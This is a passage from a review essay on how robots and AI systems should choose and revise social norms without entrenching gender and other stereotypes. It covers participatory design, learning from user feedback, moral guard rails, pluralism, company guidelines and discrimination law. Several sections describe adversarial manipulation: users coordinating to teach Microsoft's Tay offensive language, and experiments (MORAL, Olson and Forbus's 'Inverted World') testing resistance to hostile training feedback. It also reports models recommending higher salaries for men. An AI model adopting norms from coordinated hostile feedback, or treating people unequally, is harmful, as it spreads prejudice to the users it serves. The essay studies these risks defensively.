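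Fossa acknowledges that users may reject a robot that doesn't meet their expectations, but thinks designers may be able to balance acceptance against moral aims. The evidence on gender suggests that robots that break stereotypes often lose little acceptance. Perugia and Lisy's review found little sign that people generally prefer robots that fit gender roles, and in the 2022 replication the robot's reply did not affect how good people thought it would be at interesting students in robotics. Hipólito and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to learn with a robot whose gender did not match the stereotype for the subject.

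A company can therefore avoid stereotyped designs with little downside, even if doing so changes nobody's mind. It would need better evidence to sell a robot as a way to reduce prejudice, because adults in these experiments kept their biases even when they found the robot credible.

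## Who should choose the norms, and how can they be revised?

Designers can only remove a stereotype that somebody has noticed. Several researchers have therefore turned from the design of machines to the question of who chooses a machine's norms and who may change them later.

### Asking the people affected

Coggins and Steinert recommend participatory design, in which developers work out a robot's norms with its users and others it will affect. In focus groups, developers would ask people whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because their peers expect them to. Asking this should expose pluralistic ignorance. Developers would also make sure to include marginalized groups, which should make it harder for a few experts or a comfortable majority to decide for everyone.

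A focus group is a poor place to start, however, because people who hide their doubts from colleagues have the same reasons to hide them there. The Saudi men revealed their support for women's employment in an anonymous survey. Developers could likewise collect answers privately, show everyone the totals, and then hold a discussion.

How people are asked about norms also affects which ones they endorse. Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of places and asked whether one is supposed to do various things there. Half of the actions came from a list an earlier group had made for that place, and half came from lists for other places. Participants accepted more than 90% of the actions listed for that place, but also about half of those listed for other places. Some rules do apply in more than one place, but a company that asks its staff to approve a ready-made list may still get approval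 for rules that few of them would have proposed.

Inviting marginalized people to help choose norms achieves little if developers then only count the total votes. For example, a company might ask 100 visitors whether its receptionist robot should request that people uncover their faces. If 72 of the 90 visitors who never cover their faces say yes, and all ten who do say no, the rule has 72% support. Unless the company counts the two groups separately, it won't see that everyone who would be asked to uncover their face objects.

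### A trial with wellbeing robots

In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) consulted people about robots that coach users in exercises such as positive psychology. They held three workshops at University of Cambridge events, with 22 participants: six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors did a short exercise with a robot, and the others watched a video of one. Everyone then filled in a worksheet on six topics, such as equality between users and whether the robot enforces behaviour, and discussed them with the researchers.

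Several comments concerned discrimination. One participant asked why robots are always white, and another asked whether the robot's voice was gendered or racialized. Someone else worried that the robot would treat all users as white Westerners. A festival visitor preferred the smaller of two robots because the bigger one seemed more masculine and "looked down on me".

The four academics were especially worried about who would own the robot. They would not use it if their employer had access to the data. They feared that employers might make staff use it and "perform a type of wellness", and that it could become a "type of silencing strategy". Such a robot could follow every rule of polite conversation and still enforce a norm of cheerfulness that suits the employer. An employee who wanted to complain about discrimination would have good reason not to confide in it.

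Some participants also criticized the worksheet for leaving out the office and the wider setting in which a robot would work. Axelsson and colleagues widened their analysis in response, and ended with four questions that developers should answer before they deploy a robot:

- Is the robot safe, and how can we know that?
- Who is the robot built for, and with whom?
- Who owns the robot and the data?
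- Why use a robot at all?

The workshop participants changed the questions, which they could not have done by voting on a list of norms. But they did not choose any norms, so the workshops don't show whether consultation produces fairer ones. All the participants came from events at one university. To protect the festival visitors' privacy, the researchers did not record their gender or race, so we can't tell how well that group represented people whom robots might treat unfairly.

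The participants also disagreed with each other. One, a self-described engineer, thought a robot's cuteness should be a background concern, while others said it helped them relate to the robot. The four questions don't give developers a way to settle such disagreements. Axelsson and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery selects a representative sample of the population to deliberate and decide. A lottery would reduce reliance on people who happen to attend science events, but a small minority could still lose every vote.

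### Whose feedback should change a norm?

Even a well-chosen norm can go out of date, so a machine also needs a way to revise its norms. Developers can retrain it on newer text or let users correct it. Malle and colleagues propose that a robot compare corrections from all its human teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. If nurses objected when the robot interrupted male doctors but not when it interrupted female doctors, the robot could in principle ask why.

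Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose AI systems that learn continuously from the approval and disapproval of the communities they serve. Users could press a button to register disapproval, but the system could also learn from the tone of their messages, conversations they abandon, and records of why moderators banned people. Such a system would have a better chance of keeping up when a community drops a norm.

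A machine that learned its norms from its users would also be open to manipulation. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, some of whom coordinated to teach it offensive language. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) recounts that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", though it also wrote "I love feminism now". Microsoft took it down the same day.

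Leibo and colleagues recommend that a system judge whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the community's norms before learning from that user. It could also learn a new norm but wait to act on it until the norm has passed safety tests. Both precautions would have helped with Tay. But if a system trusts users more when they agree with the rest of the community, it will give less weight to dissenters and minorities, and a waiting period delays good changes as well as bad ones.

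Honest feedback can also be unrepresentative. Everyone in a community benefits from a well-taught assistant, but teaching it takes time, so most people will leave the job to others, and the few who do it will have disproportionate influence. Outsiders may also misread what they are judging. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which both human moderators and automated systems flagged posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. They also cite evidence that people who share a writer's social identity judge more accurately whether the writer's posts are toxic. This is a reason to give their feedback more weight, but the system would then need to know or guess its users' race or gender.

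An experiment in *MORAL* (2022) shows how a machine can resist some hostile feedback. The learner first infers reward functions from people's demonstrations, and then uses other people's preferences to decide how much weight each function gets. With two demonstrators, the combined reward is

$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the reward functions and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. Researchers gave the learner 25 preferences that always favoured whichever behaviour broke more vases. It nevertheless broke fewer vases as training went on, because the feedback could change only the weights, and neither demonstrator's behaviour had involved breaking vases.

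The protection works only if all the learned reward functions lead to safe behaviour. It would also preserve a prejudice that the demonstrators shared. If both habitually interrupted women, the machine would too, whatever weights were chosen.

### Fixed moral limits

Olson argues that a machine shouldn't depend on having good teachers. A machine that learns all its norms from people may learn the right norm about harming others, but only because its training data happened to be good. With different data, it would have learned the opposite just as readily. Olson proposes "moral guard rails", a small set of principles that no amount of training can override.

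The machine would distinguish what the people around it think one should do from what it should accept itself. If a Twitter user told it to hate Jews, it would record this as evidence about opinion on Twitter but reject it as a guide to its own conduct. A machine built this way could report a prejudice accurately without acting on it, and such reports could correct pluralistic ignorance.

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a version of this. They gave a program four prohibitions (on harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and restricting their access to resources) and one duty, to help others. The program applies the prohibitions with a rule of inference:

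$$(x \rightarrow y) \wedge \mathrm{IMP}(y) \Rightarrow \mathrm{IMP}(x)$$

If doing $x$ always involves doing $y$, and $y$ is impermissible, then $x$ is impermissible. The program represents kicking a dog as a way of harming it, so it infers that kicking dogs is wrong, no matter how often people say otherwise. If it finds no link between an action and its principles, it treats the action as a matter of convention and adopts the beliefs of the people around it.

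To test the program, Olson and Forbus created an "Inverted World" from questionnaires psychologists use to check whether children can tell moral rules from conventions. They took 133 descriptions of bad behaviour and reversed the verdicts, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. They trained one model with the principles and one without them on these reversed verdicts, and tested both on 109 distinct actions, 34 moral and 75 conventional. A good learner should reject the reversed moral verdicts but accept the reversed conventions. Olson and Forbus report that the model with principles could still judge moral situations correctly and also learned conventions.

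However, the test favoured the program. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a rule was moral or conventional, the researchers relabelled it to fit their principles. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. The experiment therefore shows that the guard rails can work when the program already has the relevant knowledge and people agree on which rules are moral.

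Discriminatory expectations are often harder to classify, because many of them look like manners. Olson and Forbus, for example, counted rules about forms of address as conventions. But if hospital staff call male doctors "Doctor" and female doctors by their first names, the convention is also unfair. To reject it, the program would need to recognize this difference as unfair. Otherwise, it would adopt the custom as readily as a harmless one.

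### Who sets the limits?

Research on machine ethics often avoids this question. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that researchers who study norms in groups of agents typically stipulate that some set of norms is moral, then call an agent's behaviour moral if it follows them. This gives them a clear test but doesn't justify the norms.

Olson considers the objection that guard rails merely give the people who write them a higher status than everyone else who teaches the machine. Olson replies that the principles should be very abstract, so that they depend less on one society's outlook. Olson still takes the objection seriously and calls for more thought before more engineering.

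Abstract principles leave much of the decision to whoever applies them. A ban on unfairness written in 1900 would have done little for women's right to vote if the people who wrote it had thought it fair to exclude women. The principle of freedom raises the same problem for the receptionist robot. A woman in a niqab could object that a request to uncover her face restricts her freedom, while a secular critic might answer that the veil itself restricts it. Somebody has to decide which view the robot should act on, or at least program it not to make the request when the answer is uncertain.

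The glossary of *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) defines morality as objective norms that may be absent from the minds and behaviour of any given population. If so, a machine can't find these norms by polling people, and its makers can't use a poll to prove that they chose the right ones. The makers could still publish the machine's principles and let outsiders challenge how it applies them.

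### Showing disagreement

A machine could represent several answers to a contested question instead of choosing one. Leibo and colleagues describe four versions of this idea, taken from work by Sorensen and others. The table applies each version to the question of whether women should take the minutes.

| Approach | What the system does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents a range of acceptable views | Explains why some people defend the custom and others object |
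| Steerable pluralism | Adopts the perspective a user chooses | Defends the custom for one user and criticizes it for another |
| Distributional pluralism | Varies its answers to match the population | Supports the custom in a quarter of its answers if a quarter of people do |
| Jury pluralism | Combines many people's views into one answer | Recommends that everyone take turns |

A system that shows that people disagree about a norm can weaken the impression that everyone supports it. But someone has to decide which views count as acceptable. Presenting the belief that women should defer to men as one reasonable opinion among several may restore some of the respectability it was losing. Whoever decides to leave the belief out is taking a side, which may well be the right choice.

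Neutral answers may not calm people down either. Leibo and colleagues know of no evidence that they make users less polarized, and they point out that some users are outraged when a chatbot stays neutral after they expected it to take a side. In several experiments on social media, showing people opposing views either had no effect or increased polarization. These results may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer differs from a feed full of friends' opinions.

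Disagreement is easier to describe than to act on. A robot that chairs a meeting has to ask somebody to take the minutes. If a quarter of people thought women should do it, and the robot therefore asked only women in a quarter of its meetings, it would represent opinion accurately but treat the women in those meetings unfairly. Combining people's views into one answer is more practical. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI mediator that drafts a statement of a group's position, collects each member's criticism and revises the draft, while members rank the alternatives. This can find a compromise that nobody had proposed, such as taking turns, but if all the members share a prejudice, the statement would express it.

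### Appropriate behaviour and unjust norms

Leibo and colleagues prefer many different systems to a single system that represents everyone. In their theory, a norm is behaviour that strangers in a society customarily encourage by showing approval of it or disapproval of its opposite. These signs of approval and disapproval are called sanctions. What is appropriate depends on the setting, so an assistant may swear when helping a comedy writer but not when helping a kindergarten teacher. People disagree deeply about values, and societies hold together through ways of managing conflict, such as courts and customs of politeness, rather than through shared goals.

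They therefore propose that a large developer build a base model with basic legal and ethical safeguards, and that communities adapt copies of it to their own norms. A community could decide how its assistant should speak, so nobody would have to accept a compromise designed for the whole world. This would reduce the power of distant experts and national majorities.

The theory explains how unjust norms survive, but it offers no standard for rejecting them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people may discriminate because it seems appropriate, and that many once thought slavery appropriate. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and others in which women were more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. Leibo and colleagues had earlier praised some of these tasks, such as doing one's share of administrative work, as public-spirited.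 A norm can thus benefit a group while placing most of the burden on some of its members.

Learning from sanctions is particularly risky with prescriptive stereotypes, because people penalize women who take charge. A machine that learned what was appropriate from these sanctions would learn to treat taking charge as inappropriate for women, and this would accurately reflect what the community enforces.

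Leibo and colleagues expect competition to discourage harmful discrimination, since a community that tolerates it is unlikely to attract many new users. This may work for apps that people can easily leave, but not for an employee who can't choose another office robot or a patient who can't choose another ward. Some communities also attract members because of their prejudices. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and say that whether the developer should prevent such uses depends on the circumstances and the law. Their proposal therefore needs limits from outside the community.

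### Developers' guidelines

The companies that develop language models set many of those limits. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that the company's assistant should not discriminate based on protected traits unless the law requires it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models states that Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not share its own opinions on them. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to discriminate illegally against their users.

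Such guidelines give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, and they also show how much the company decides. Leibo and colleagues explain that a company can instruct the people who rate a model's answers to apply its rubric rather than their own preferences, much as a judge instructs a jury to apply the law. Users who assume that a model reflects the views of thousands of ordinary raters may be getting the views of whoever wrote the rubric.

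A written rule against discrimination doesn't ensure equal treatment. Born and colleagues found that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic recommended higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications. Applying a rule about contested questions also requires deciding which questions are contested. Some communities disagree about whether mothers should work outside the home, while others consider the matter settled, so a model that is balanced by one country's standards may seem biased in another.

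### What the law covers

Discrimination law applies to the organization that uses a robot, not to the robot. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, covers employers and businesses that serve the public. It prohibits indirect discrimination on grounds such as religion or sex, unless the organization's rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a bank's receptionist robot asked everyone to uncover their faces, a woman in a niqab could challenge the request, and the bank would have to justify it, perhaps as a security measure.

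A woman who objected to the masculine voice of a robot that gives orders would have a weaker case, because a court would find it hard to trace any harm to a single machine.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their use. It classifies systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, so their providers will have to check the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. A robot that greets visitors would normally fall outside the high-risk category. The category includes systems meant to allocate work according to people's personal traits, but it is unclear whether it would cover a robot that had merely learned to ask women to take the minutes.

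The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer's wellbeing robot could break this rule, so the ban could address some of the academics' fears in Cambridge. But Axelsson and colleagues think the Act may still leave gaps where AI systems interact socially with people. They say wellbeing products fall into a grey area outside the strict rules for medical devices, and the international safety standard for personal care robots doesn't appear to cover psychological or emotional harm.

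Even where the law applies, someone has to detect the discrimination. A visitor who got a nod instead of a handshake would need the robot's records or a series of paired tests to prove a pattern, and usually only the company that owns the robot can provide either.
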